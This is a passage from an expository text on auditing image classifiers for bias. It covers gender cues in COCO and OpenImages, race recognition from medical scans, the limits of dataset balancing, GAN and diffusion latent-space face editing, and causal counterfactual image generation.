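Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, applied this procedure to COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs that researchers use to train and test object recognition. They labelled a COCO picture female if at least two of its five captions contained a word such as "woman" or "girl", labelled pictures male by the same rule, and dropped pictures whose captions mentioned both genders. OpenImages already had labels for perceived gender. Men outnumber women in both collections.

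The table gives the AUC for different versions of the pictures. A dash marks a test the team ran only on COCO.

| What the classifier receives | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% | 81.1% |
| Photograph with the face covered | 92.0% | 79.8% |
| Person without the background | 92.7% | – |
| Background, with the person's exact shape blacked out | 79.6% | – |
| Background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
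| Person's silhouette, in white on black | 74.8% | – |
| Positions of 17 body points, such as shoulders and knees | 64.8% | – |
| White rectangle on black, marking the person's size and place | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| List of the objects in the picture | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| Average red, green and blue values | 58.0% | 59.1% |

In the last row, the classifier receives only three numbers per photograph and still beats chance on both collections. Colour also helps when shapes are hard to recognise. When Meister and colleagues shrank the COCO pictures to 28 pixels a side, the AUC was 61.9% in colour but only 51.9% in greyscale.

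Posture alone carries some information. After the team rescaled the body points to a standard size and centred them, the AUC was 58.0%. The poses that the classifier rated most male tended to be small and active, such as jumping or playing a sport, and those it rated most female tended to be large and still. In COCO, people labelled female fill 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for people labelled male.

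For the object test, the classifier received only a list of which of COCO's 80 annotated object types appeared in each picture. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the types that counted most towards "male", while hair driers, handbags and teddy bears counted towards "female". With only ten object types chosen at random, the classifier still reached an AUC of 58.0%, so the information is not confined to a few stereotyped objects.

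### Overlapping cues

Removing the background from the COCO photographs lowers the gender classifier's AUC by only 0.7 points, yet the classifier still reaches 70.8% when a rectangle covers the person. The background does contain information about gender, but most of it is also in the person's appearance, so removing the background makes little difference while the person is visible. An auditor who ran only the first test might conclude that the background has almost nothing to do with gender. To find out what a region contributes, the auditor has to hide it in one test and everything else in another.

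This overlap is a large part of why attributes are entangled in real photographs. If someone edits only the face of a man on a skateboard, his build, clothes, posture and surroundings all still suggest a man. Editing all of them at once would again make it unclear which change affected the score.

Hiding a person can also leave cues. Blacking out the person's exact shape leaves a silhouette, which helps explain why the AUC is 79.6% with that method and 70.8% with a rectangle. Even the rectangle shows the person's size and position, which alone give an AUC of 58.0%.

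A low AUC is weaker evidence than a high one, because the classifier may have missed cues that were there. On OpenImages, the AUC rose from 81.1% to 89.6% when Meister and colleagues blacked out everything outside a box around the person. Blacking out the background adds no information except where the person is, so the classifier trained on whole photographs must have missed a good deal. A classifier trained on COCO reached 91.2% on whole OpenImages photographs, ten points more than the one trained on OpenImages, which confirms that cues were missed.

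Differences of a few points between cues mean little, because the choice of black and white can shift a result by that much. In the test that leaves only a rectangle, the OpenImages result was 62.2% with one choice and 58.7% with another.

### How a collection acquires such cues

The average colour of a photograph can indicate gender. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many pictures labelled male show grassy sports fields, while many labelled female show a person close up, generally with lighter skin. The grass makes the average colour greener, and the close-ups bring it nearer to the colour of skin.

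Such differences can enter a dataset at several stages. People photograph men and women in different places and activities, and choose which pictures to put online. Researchers then often gather pictures through search engines, whose results have gender and geographic biases. The resulting dataset reflects all of this, even if every label is correct.

Both collections share some cues. With a rectangle over the person, a classifier trained on COCO reached 60.7% on OpenImages, and one trained on OpenImages reached 57.9% on COCO. These figures are lower than when the training and test pictures came from the same collection, so other cues are probably specific to one collection. The cues don't come from the network's earlier training. The main classifier was first trained on ImageNet, a general collection with known gender biases, but one first trained on pictures without people still reached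 68.6% on COCO's backgrounds.

Meister and colleagues conclude that the output of a gender classifier is a nearly incoherent concept, which might amount to the gender of the person most likely to be holding an umbrella. This is a problem for anyone who uses such a classifier to check an edited picture, because the output may change to "man" as a result of a change in the background.

### Race in medical images

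X-rays show no hairstyles and few clothes, and radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from these images. Their three chest X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University, each contained more than 220,000 images from more than 50,000 patients.

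The AUC for recognising Asian, Black or White patients was between 97% and 99% on new patients from the same collection, and between 91% and 98% on patients from a different collection. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients in other kinds of image, with AUCs of 96% for chest CT scans, 91% for X-rays of the neck and 81% for mammograms.

The team then looked for a simple explanation of how the network recognised race. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 55%, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 61%. A combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 65%. Among patients with no disease finding, the network still recognised race with an AUC above 91%. Disease may still contribute, since the AUC fell to 75% when the team trained on a dataset in which diseases were equally distributed. However, equalizing usually means discarding images, which also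 makes a classifier worse.

The researchers could not locate the cue by hiding parts of the X-rays. When they divided each image into a grid of nine squares, removing any one square had little effect, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. When they filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine texture, radiologists could no longer tell that the result was an X-ray, but the network could still recognise race. The network also did better than chance on images of four pixels by four, which have no fine texture.

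Overall brightness is informative too. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) reduced each image to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, discarding the image's structure. A classifier could identify race from these counts, much as Meister and colleagues' classifier could use average colour.

### Anatomy or the way the image was taken

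If the cue to a patient's race comes from machine settings, a hospital could standardise them, but if it comes from the body, removing it may also remove signs of disease. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that settings were the explanation, because networks trained on images from a single hospital or one type of equipment still recognised race.

Later work on chest X-rays gives imaging settings a larger role. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter, which found that technical parameters, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken, were major contributors to racial encoding. These parameters can vary within one hospital because staff often X-ray bedridden patients from the front with portable machines and other patients from behind.

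Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing how the images look. They trained a race classifier and selected the X-rays it most confidently assigned to White or Asian patients. Their system then used language models to describe possible differences between the two sets and ranked these descriptions by how well they separated the images. Differences for the White set included more implanted ports for delivering drugs and a typical position of the breathing tube. Seven of the top ten differences for the Asian set described normal findings.

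Shen and colleagues infer that race recognition depends largely on non-biological factors, but the evidence is only suggestive. RadDiff looks for differences that can be described in the language of radiology reports, so it would probably miss a slight shift in grey levels. Its first answer was correct for only 47% of the image sets with a known difference. Also, a feature that is more common in one set may not be the one the classifier used.

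In brain scans, anatomy seems to matter more. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, split each MRI scan into an image that kept the shape of the brain and a list of numbers that captured contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. They trained classifiers on each part. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged across groups. Chance is 50%.

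| Training data | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 96% | 91% |
| Anatomy | 96% | 93% |
| Contrast | 78% | 68% |

The difference grew when Avci and colleagues trained on one of their three collections and tested on another. Race recognition from anatomy then ranged from 82% to 99%, while recognition from contrast fell to 50% in three of the six cases and never exceeded 70%. Scanner settings seem to indicate race only at sites that happened to scan racial groups differently.

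The two parts were not fully separate, however. A classifier could still match the anatomical images to the correct one of 15 scanner and protocol groups 42.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. Some of what Avci and colleagues count as anatomy may therefore be a trace of the scanner, though that trace should not help much at a new site.

*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2024) applied the hiding procedure to heart scans from 218 Black and 218 White participants, matched by age and sex. A classifier recognised race in 95.9% of whole images and in 91.3% of images with the heart blurred. Cropping the images closely around the heart reduced accuracy to 55.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In heat maps of the regions that influenced the classifier, the highlighted areas were most often fat under the skin or imaging artefacts. The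 Black participants had a higher average body-mass index, so the fat may partly reflect weight.

The heart carries some information about the attribute. A classifier reached 74.2% accuracy using only the outlines that experts had drawn around the heart's chambers. These outlines show where the heart lies in the frame, which cropping hides. A classifier trained on a few hundred people may also miss weak cues.

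Heart ultrasound gave yet another result. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. The experiments suggested that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. An explanation that holds for one kind of scan may therefore not hold for another.

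### A detectable cue may go unused

All these tests train a classifier to find the attribute, but a classifier trained to find skateboards or pneumonia may ignore the same cues. Meister and colleagues say that a cue in a dataset need not influence a model trained for another purpose, and may do no harm if it does. They also warn against treating the AUC as a measure of fairness.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested the difference on 230,697 X-rays. A trained network condenses each image into a list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the part of those numbers that an attribute predicts linearly, then measured how much worse a simple classifier became at detecting ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs.

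| Attribute | AUC for recognising it | Average loss in AUC for findings after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 94.2% | less than 0.1 points |
| Race (Black or White) | 83% | 0.15 points |
| Heart failure | 77.4% | 1.8 points |

Sex was the easiest attribute to recognise and among the least useful for detecting disease. The classifiers' AUC still differed between racial groups by 6.9 points on average, many times the loss from subtracting race. Kim and colleagues link these gaps to differences in how common the findings were in each group.

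The subtraction was incomplete, since a more flexible classifier could still recover race afterwards with an AUC of 91%. Kim and colleagues also left the networks unchanged. A network trained end to end on diagnoses has more opportunity to learn race as a shortcut, and some evidence suggests that this happens. MIT News (2024) reported on research in which the models best at predicting patients' demographics also had the largest fairness gaps. This is a correlation between models, however, and something else about them could explain both.

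Sutariya and Petersen measured how much information about race a disease classifier retains. They trained networks to diagnose chest X-rays, froze them, and trained a small added classifier to recognise race from the features they extracted. The AUC was only 64%, compared with at least 97% for the networks that Gichoya and colleagues had trained to recognise race. The studies used different patient groups and image selections, so the comparison is rough. Sutariya and Petersen also cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who could recognise race about as well using features from a network trained on ordinary pictures as from one trained on disease. This suggests learning to diagnose had added little information about race.

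They then tried to reduce the information further. On X-rays from another hospital system, cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 62.3% to 59.3% and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered it to 56.6%, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 74.2% to 69.6%. Neither method made a clear difference on patients from the collection used in training.

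Sometimes a classifier reproduces a pattern linked to the attribute. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined pictures of skin diseases that people had labelled with visible signs such as erythema (redness). Among pictures of the same disease, the odds of an erythema label on dark skin were 0.17 times those on light skin. A model trained on these labels never received the patients' skin type, yet its predictions on new pictures had an odds ratio of 0.25. It must have learned the pattern from the pictures, possibly from skin colour.

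Unequal errors can also arise without such a shortcut. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes differences between groups to their shared decision threshold. If patients without the disease tend to get higher scores in one group, for example because more of them have other illnesses, a single threshold will produce more false alarms in that group. An auditor who has located a cue therefore still has to test the classifier that people will use.

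### Why balancing the dataset does not remove the cues

Collecting equal numbers of men and women does little to help, because it does not alter what the pictures of each group look like. If 10% of the men and 1% of the women are pictured with skateboards, removing men at random leaves those percentages about the same. When Meister and colleagues repeated their COCO tests on a balanced set, the AUC fell from 93.4% to 93.3% for whole photographs and from 70.7% to 69.4% for backgrounds with a rectangle over the person. No test changed by more than two points.

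A more thorough approach balances the sexes within each combination of other characteristics. Suppose a collection has 300 women and 100 men in kitchens, and 50 women and 550 men on sports fields. Keeping 100 of each sex in kitchens and 50 of each on sports fields removes the link between sex and setting, but it leaves only 300 of the original 1,000 photographs. Each further characteristic divides the groups again and usually means discarding more photographs.

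As labels are added, the number of groups soon exceeds the number of photographs. CelebA's 40 yes-or-no labels allow 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, so its some 200,000 photographs can cover at most one combination in 5.5 million. Many of the combinations are impossible, such as bald people with blond hair, but even a much shorter list of labels produces too many groups. Sex and 16 other labels define 131,072 groups, with an average of about one and a half photographs each. Many groups would be empty, and sampling from the existing photographs could not fill them.

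Balancing each label separately requires far fewer photographs but can leave sex fully predictable. Suppose that in one collection, women always wear hats outdoors and never indoors, while men do the opposite. If half of each sex are outdoors, half of each sex also wear hats, so both labels are balanced. But the two labels together always reveal a person's sex.

Even a collection balanced across every combination of its labels could still be unbalanced in features nobody had labelled. CelebA's 40 labels, for example, don't include the picture's average colour or its background. Researchers could add labels for these once they knew to look for them, as Meister and colleagues did for colour. Gichoya and colleagues could not find any feature in the chest X-rays that explained how models recognised race, so they had nothing specific to balance.

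## Editing faces in a generator's latent space

Face generators can produce combinations of attributes that a collection of photographs lacks. From about 2019 to 2023, they gave auditors their first practical substitute for changing an attribute's value in a table. An auditor could generate a face, adjust the numbers that encode it, generate it again with a beard or darker skin, and run the classifier on both images.

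The programs were generative adversarial networks (GANs), the kind of system FairGAN uses to generate table rows. The generator G turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector z, into an image G(z). The same vector always produces the same face, and nearby vectors produce similar faces. A typical vector has 512 numbers, while a 1,024 × 1,024 image has more than three million colour values, so a small change to z alters many pixels together.

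Normally, no single number in z stands for sex or age. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, located such attributes in four steps:

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random latent vectors.
2. Score each face for gender, age, smiling, eyeglasses and pose with an attribute classifier, trained mainly on CelebA's annotations.
3. For each attribute, take the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and train a linear classifier to tell their latent vectors apart.
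4. Rescale the linear classifier's weights to a length of one. The result is the attribute's direction, d.

The edited face is G(z + λd). The size of λ determines how much the face changes, and its sign determines whether, for example, the face looks older or younger.

For gender, the linear classifier correctly classified 98.7% of held-out faces with extreme scores, but only 84.2% of the full set, which includes many ambiguous faces. For age, the figures were 97.9% and 75.3%. When Shen and colleagues moved a face more than five units from an attribute's boundary, where random vectors almost never lie, it stopped looking like the same person.

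### The geometry of entanglement

Suppose the direction for make-up is d₁ and the direction for looking female is d₂. Their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how much they overlap. For directions of length one, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Let it be 0.6, as with d₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₂ = (1, 0). (A real direction has hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the problem.)

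A face's score for an attribute is the dot product of its latent vector with that attribute's direction. One step along d₁ therefore raises the make-up score by 1 and the female score by 0.6. To prevent the second change, the auditor subtracts the part of d₁ that lies along d₂:

d₁ − 0.6 d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8)

This has a length of 0.8, so dividing by 0.8 gives the corrected direction (0, 1).

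| One step along | Change in make-up | Change in looking female |
|---|---|---|
| Original direction (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Corrected direction (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |

The correction is called orthogonalization. Each corrected step changes make-up less, so a full unit now takes 1.25 steps. In general, if the dot product is c, a corrected step moves the first attribute by √(1 − c²).

Shen and colleagues measured dot products between the latent directions for different attributes. These were 0.49 for looking older and looking male, 0.52 for looking male and wearing eyeglasses, and 0.38 for looking older and wearing eyeglasses. The directions for smiling and pose were almost at right angles to all the others. Editing faces to look older also tended to make them look male, and subtracting the gender component from the age direction corrected this. Given these dot products, a step of length 1 that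 changes gender but leaves both age and eyeglasses alone moves gender by 0.79.

The overlaps partly reflect the GAN's training photographs of celebrities, in which older men wear glasses more often than other people. Among the generated faces, the correlation between looking older and looking male was 0.42, close to the dot product of the age and gender directions.

### When orthogonalization fails

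The arithmetic assumes that each direction captures only its own attribute. If two labels nearly always occur together, the training data contain little evidence for separating them with a linear classifier. When the two directions have a dot product of 0.95, a corrected step moves the first attribute by only 0.31, and much of what remains of the first direction may be noise. When the dot product is 1, the correction removes the first direction entirely.

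Weaker correlations can also corrupt a direction. If most of the faces with make-up in the sample have long hair, the classifier can use hair to recognise make-up, and d₁ will partly encode hair length. Subtracting the gender direction removes only the part of the hair-length effect that overlaps with gender. If nobody has labelled hair length, the auditor has no hair-length direction to subtract.

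Shen and colleagues found a case in which a dot product near zero was misleading. StyleGAN, a later GAN, first converts z into a second vector, w, which usually separates attributes better. But moving w along the age direction they found added eyeglasses as well as making the face look older, even though that direction was almost at right angles to the eyeglasses direction. Subtracting the overlap between the two directions therefore changed almost nothing. The longer version of the study, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), acknowledges that the correction requires the attributes to be independent in the latent space.

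Straight directions also fail where the space is curved. Suppose that moving a distance v along the corrected direction changes the second attribute by 0.1 × v². The change is only 0.1 after one step but 0.9 after three, almost as much as a full step along the second attribute's own direction. *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* (Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by recalculating the direction at each point to change the chosen features most while holding others constant, so that the steps formed a curved path. Someone must specify which features to hold constant, so the method doesn't protect features nobody has thought of.

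### Testing a smile classifier

Denton and colleagues used latent directions to audit their smile classifier, leaving out gender for the reasons described earlier. They trained a GAN on CelebA and trained a separate network, an encoder, to estimate a picture's latent vector. For each attribute, they encoded 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it, then used a linear classifier to find the direction between the two sets of vectors.

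The smile classifier was right about 89.3% of CelebA's photographs, but its errors differed between groups:

| Photographs | Unsmiling faces classified as smiling | Smiling faces classified as unsmiling |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy make-up | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| No heavy make-up | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Not labelled male | 16.5% | 5.0% |
| Labelled male | 11.9% | 11.2% |

The classifier tends to report smiles on faces with heavy make-up. These figures don't reveal whether the make-up is responsible, since celebrities who wear it also differ from the others in hair, gender and much else. To test make-up itself, Denton and colleagues measured the average change in the classifier's score f when they moved generated faces along the direction d:

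S(d) = average of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

If an edit raises one face's score from 0.40 to 0.55 and another's from 0.70 to 0.75, and leaves a third at 0.20, the sensitivity is the average change, (0.15 + 0.05 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07. Rises and falls can cancel out in this average, just as changes in favour of men and women cancelled out in Themis's group score. Denton and colleagues therefore also counted how often the answer changed from "not smiling" to "smiling" and how often it changed the other way.

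The classifier was sensitive to several attributes that should be irrelevant to smiling. Its scores changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit, and they changed most for faces it had originally classified with low confidence. In some pairs, the prediction flipped even though the mouths looked nearly identical.

However, moving faces along the make-up direction sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair, even though Denton and colleagues had balanced the examples by CelebA's "Male" label to prevent this. If the score changes a lot, the classifier may therefore be biased by make-up, or the edit may have changed something else that affects the score, such as the beard. If the edit slightly altered the mouth, the classifier's new answer might even be correct.

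Denton and colleagues proposed separating these explanations by asking people which attributes seem to differ between the two pictures. They checked the smiles only by looking at examples themselves and left a larger human study to future work. The classifier's scores were sensitive to the edits, but the experiment could not establish that the named attributes accounted for all of that sensitivity.

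They also warned against reading cause and effect into the latent space. A dot product is the same in either order, so if adding make-up makes a face look more female by 0.6, making it look more female adds 0.6 of make-up. A structural causal model could let sex influence make-up but not the reverse, which latent directions cannot express.

### Grids of matched faces

In their 2020 study of gender classifiers, Balakrishnan and colleagues had people check every edit. They generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and asked annotators, rather than an attribute classifier, to rate them because a classifier's biases could enter the latent directions. After they orthogonalized these directions, shortening the hair no longer made faces look noticeably more masculine.

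They then produced 1,000 grids of eight faces each. Each grid starts from one random vector, which the program moves to a point that is neutral for gender, skin tone and hair length. From there it generates all eight combinations of male or female, light or dark skin, and short or medium-length hair. The faces in a grid should otherwise look alike.

Five annotators rated each of the 13,000 images on eight scales, including age, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake the image looked. The 520,000 ratings took about ten hours to collect and cost about $6,240, at 1.2 cents each. If annotators saw a man in an image generated to show a woman, the study counted it as a man.

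The team removed images that looked fake or were ambiguous in gender, skin tone or hair length, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. Leaving out children and teenagers reduced the number to 5,335. Since many grids had lost some of their faces, the groups no longer matched exactly. The ratings made it possible to adjust for the remaining differences with a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

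Here p is the probability that the classifier gets a face's gender wrong, and each x is 1 if the face has a given property, such as dark skin or a beard, and 0 if it doesn't. Each β estimates the effect of one property with the others held fixed. For example, a β of 0.7 would roughly double the odds of an error.

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained one gender classifier on CelebA and another on FairFace, a collection designed to be more balanced. They compared two ways of measuring bias. An observational test compares error rates between groups on unaltered pictures, while an experimental test changes the attribute and measures how the errors change.

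The observational test on the parliamentary portraits again suggested bias by gender and skin colour. The experimental test on the grids showed effects of gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up, but a negligible effect of skin colour. Both classifiers made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on women with longer hair.

The portrait test suggests adding photographs of darker-skinned women to the training data, while the grid test suggests adding photographs of long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, as well as more children, teenagers and possibly older people.

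The experiment's edits also changed features they were not meant to change. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which may explain why longer hair did not cause more errors on men. Changing a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings. The regression could adjust for beards, because annotators had rated facial hair, but not for earrings, which they had not rated. If the classifiers used earrings to recognise women, the test would have underestimated their errors on dark-skinned women without earrings.

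### What matching leaves out

Matching can also remove differences that affect real people. Suppose a classifier gets the gender of 30% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women wrong, whatever their skin tone. In some population, short hair is more common among darker-skinned women:

| | Share with short hair | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 60% | 20.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 10% | 7.5% |

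An experiment that matches hair length will correctly show that skin tone has no effect. But the classifier still fails darker-skinned women more than twice as often, and the reason matters little to a woman it has misclassified. The experiment checks whether skin tone itself changes the result, while the observational test measures which group bears more of the errors. This distinction resembles the one between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

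Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that observational tests give useful information about disparate impact in the population tested, but object that the result may not hold elsewhere. In the example, if 20% of both groups had short hair, both would have a 10% error rate and the gap would disappear. Someone who knows the effect of each attribute and how common it is in a new population can predict the gap there. This works only if the experiment included all the attributes that matter. It also requires figures for the new population, and parliamentarians' portraits cannot provide those for, say, job applicants.

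An auditor who wants to repair a classifier therefore needs the experiment, while one who wants to know whom it currently harms needs photographs of the people it will be used on. The choice also depends on how the auditor defines the attribute. If hairstyle is part of what race means in a society, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument would allow, matching on hair removes part of the attribute being studied.

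### Face recognition

A face recognition system compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same person. Testing it with generated faces is harder because they have no real identity to check its answer against. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) used people's judgements of identity instead.

They began with 100 generated faces and moved each one along latent directions for race and gender to produce six versions, one male and one female for each of three races (White, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version. This gave 10,200 pictures, from which they formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 pairs meant to show two different people of the same race and gender. Nine annotators rated each pair. They discarded the two highest and two lowest ratings and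 averaged the other five.

All three recognition models tested made the fewest errors on White faces. When pose varied, one model did significantly worse on Black women, and when age varied, all three did worst on Black men. Differences by gender were less consistent. The models were also much better at telling two people apart when the two differed in race or gender, so a test made up mostly of such pairs would overstate the models' accuracy.

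If the generator had produced less variety among Black faces than among White ones, Black pairs would have been harder for any system. The annotators' judgements are some evidence against this, because they showed no statistical difference between groups in how alike the pairs looked. But people are generally better at recognising faces from their own group, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world. The team also used an attribute classifier to find the race and gender directions, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided using one.

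### Commercial image labels

Companies also sell classifiers that take any photograph and assign it labels such as "nurse" or "scientist". In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) tested classifiers from Amazon, Google, IBM and Clarifai on web pictures of people in 129 occupations.

Another kind of generator can edit real photographs directly. An encoder E compresses a photograph x into a code, and a decoder D rebuilds the photograph from the code and a separate attribute value a, so that D(E(x), a) ≈ x. During training, a discriminator learns to predict a from the code, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. If this works, the decoder can get the attribute only from a, which then functions much like a column in a table. However, as the X-ray experiments showed, a stronger classifier may still recover an attribute that a weaker one cannot.

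Joo and Kärkkäinen made seven versions of each face, from more feminine to more masculine, and pasted only the edited facial skin back into the photograph. Hair, clothes and background stayed the same. For each label, they counted how many photographs received it at each value of a, divided by the number for the neutral face, and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line measures the classifier's sensitivity:

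| Company | More common for feminine faces | More common for masculine faces |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nurse (−0.031) | Attorney (0.113) |
| Google | Secretary (−0.140) | Engineer (0.038) |
| IBM | Newsreader (−0.090) | Scientist (0.254) |
| Clarifai | Receptionist (−0.268) | Film director (0.342) |

The training photographs covered values of a from −1 to 1. A slope of −0.140 means that, across that range, the frequency of Google's "secretary" label falls by 28% of its frequency for the neutral face. When the researchers varied race instead, IBM's "scientist" label was more common for Black faces, and Clarifai's "beautiful" label was more common for White faces.

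The labels broadly followed the gender balance of the occupations, and Joo and Kärkkäinen suggest that the classifiers learned this pattern at least partly from biased pictures on the web. They listed only labels with statistically significant slopes steeper than 0.03, so the table does not represent the typical label. But changing only the skin of the face probably understates the effect of a person's whole appearance. It also creates unusual combinations, such as a masculine face with a hairstyle that viewers associate with women.

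### Balancing the training data

Latent edits can also help prevent bias. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) uses them to add training images in which the sensitive attribute no longer predicts the label.

Suppose the task is to recognise smiles, and women smile more often than men in the training photographs. For each generated face, the method produces a partner with the opposite gender score and the same smile score. Let g and t be the directions for gender and smiling, c their dot product, and s the face's gender score, which is zero at the boundary between male and female. The partner's latent vector is

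z′ = z − 2s / (1 − c²) × (g − c t)

If c = 0.6 and a face has a gender score of 1 and a smile score of 0.5, the vector moves by −3.125 × (g − 0.6 t). This changes the gender score by −3.125 × (1 − 0.36) = −2, from 1 to −1, and leaves the smile score unchanged, since −3.125 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0. Moving the vector by −2 units along the gender direction alone would also lower the smile score by 1.2, to −0.7, and remove the smile.

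Both faces get the same smile label, so in the added data each label is equally common on both sides of the gender boundary. The method resembles copying each record of a table with the sex column flipped, but flipping the column left the proxies as informative as before. A latent edit also changes the visible proxies included in the gender direction, such as make-up or hair length, so they too become less useful for predicting the label.

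However, the weaknesses of latent directions remain. The corrected move in the example covers 2.5 units instead of 2, and longer moves are more likely to distort a face. If the smile direction is inaccurate, some partners will have a different expression but keep the original label, and the classifier will learn from these incorrect labels.

### What replaced these generators

GANs of this kind are now mostly of historical interest for fairness testing. One reason is that editing a real person's photograph requires first finding a latent vector that reproduces the photograph. Shen and colleagues found that one of their GANs tended to turn an East Asian person into a Western one even before any edit, though StyleGAN did much better. *LatRef-Diff* (2026) also describes a trade-off between reproducing a photograph faithfully and being able to edit it.

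Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps, have largely replaced GANs. Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces*, used a diffusion model partly because GANs produce faces with too little variety. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) rejects earlier GAN-based edits as unreliable for testing counterfactual fairness, because of their low image quality and unintended changes. It uses a diffusion model that follows written instructions instead.

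Some diffusion-based systems still use latent directions. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) learns linear directions for facial movements in the latent space of a diffusion-based generator and removes their overlap with other attributes, much as Shen and colleagues did. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) replaces directions with a trained editing network because the directions are often not at right angles to one another. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) argues that attributes are harder to separate in diffusion models because generating a picture in many steps leaves their latent space without a clear structure.

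Edits made with newer generators still need checking. Ramesh and colleagues made 91,200 edits with their diffusion model, then filtered out those with distorted faces or unwanted changes to produce a collection of about 15,000 images.

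## Editing images with a causal model

Shen and colleagues' edits for age also added eyeglasses, which are correlated with age in photographs of celebrities. Grey hair is correlated with age too, but ageing causes it. Someone who wants to see how a woman of 34 would look at 65 will probably want the grey hair and not the glasses.

A latent direction reflects only which features occur together, so it cannot separate the features that age causes from those that only correlate with it. If the editor subtracts every feature that overlaps with age, the hair colour also stays the same, and the result is an old face with a young person's hair colour.

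The editor therefore has to decide which features are effects of the attribute. A causal graph records these decisions as arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from age to hair colour means that editing age should also change hair colour. If no arrows lead from age to gender, editing age should leave gender unchanged, even in a collection where most of the older people are men. A classifier can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still fail group fairness, partly because some features are correlated with the sensitive attribute without being effects of it.

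### Editing one face

*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) combines a causal graph with an image generator. Its program, ImageCFGen, applies to photographs the same abduction, action and prediction steps that Kusner and colleagues applied to table rows. The user supplies the graph, and the program uses labelled photographs to learn an encoder E, a generator G and equations for the attributes. E and G both take the attributes as an extra input.

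In their causal model, Dash and colleagues drew arrows from age to grey hair, receding hairline and eyeglasses. They thought it reasonable to assume that older people are more likely to have each of these, so their program may add glasses when it makes a face older.

In this example, photograph x shows a smiling young woman with brown hair and no glasses. In the hypothetical training photographs, 20% of young people and 40% of older people have grey hair, and 5% and 15%, respectively, wear glasses. A simple equation for grey hair gives each person a noise term between 0 and 1, and the hair is grey if that term is below 0.2 for a young person or 0.4 for an older person. The equation for glasses works the same way, with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15.

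1. Abduction: the encoder computes the latent code z = E(x, a), where a is the list of her attributes. The code holds what the labels leave out, such as the shape of her face, her pose and the background. The program also infers her noise terms. Since she is young and her hair isn't grey, her noise term for hair must lie between 0.2 and 1. Say it is 0.3, and her noise term for glasses is 0.6.
2. Action: the program sets her age to "old" and removes any arrows that lead into age, so that the causes of age stay as they were.
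3. Prediction: the program recalculates the effects of age. Her hair turns grey, because 0.3 is below 0.4. She still has no glasses, because 0.6 is above 0.15. No arrow leads from age to smiling, so she keeps her smile. The generator then draws the picture from her old code and the new attributes.

In one formula, with a′ for the new attributes, the edited picture is

x′ = G(E(x, a), a′)

If grey hair affected other attributes, the program would update those next and continue down the graph until every affected attribute had its new value.

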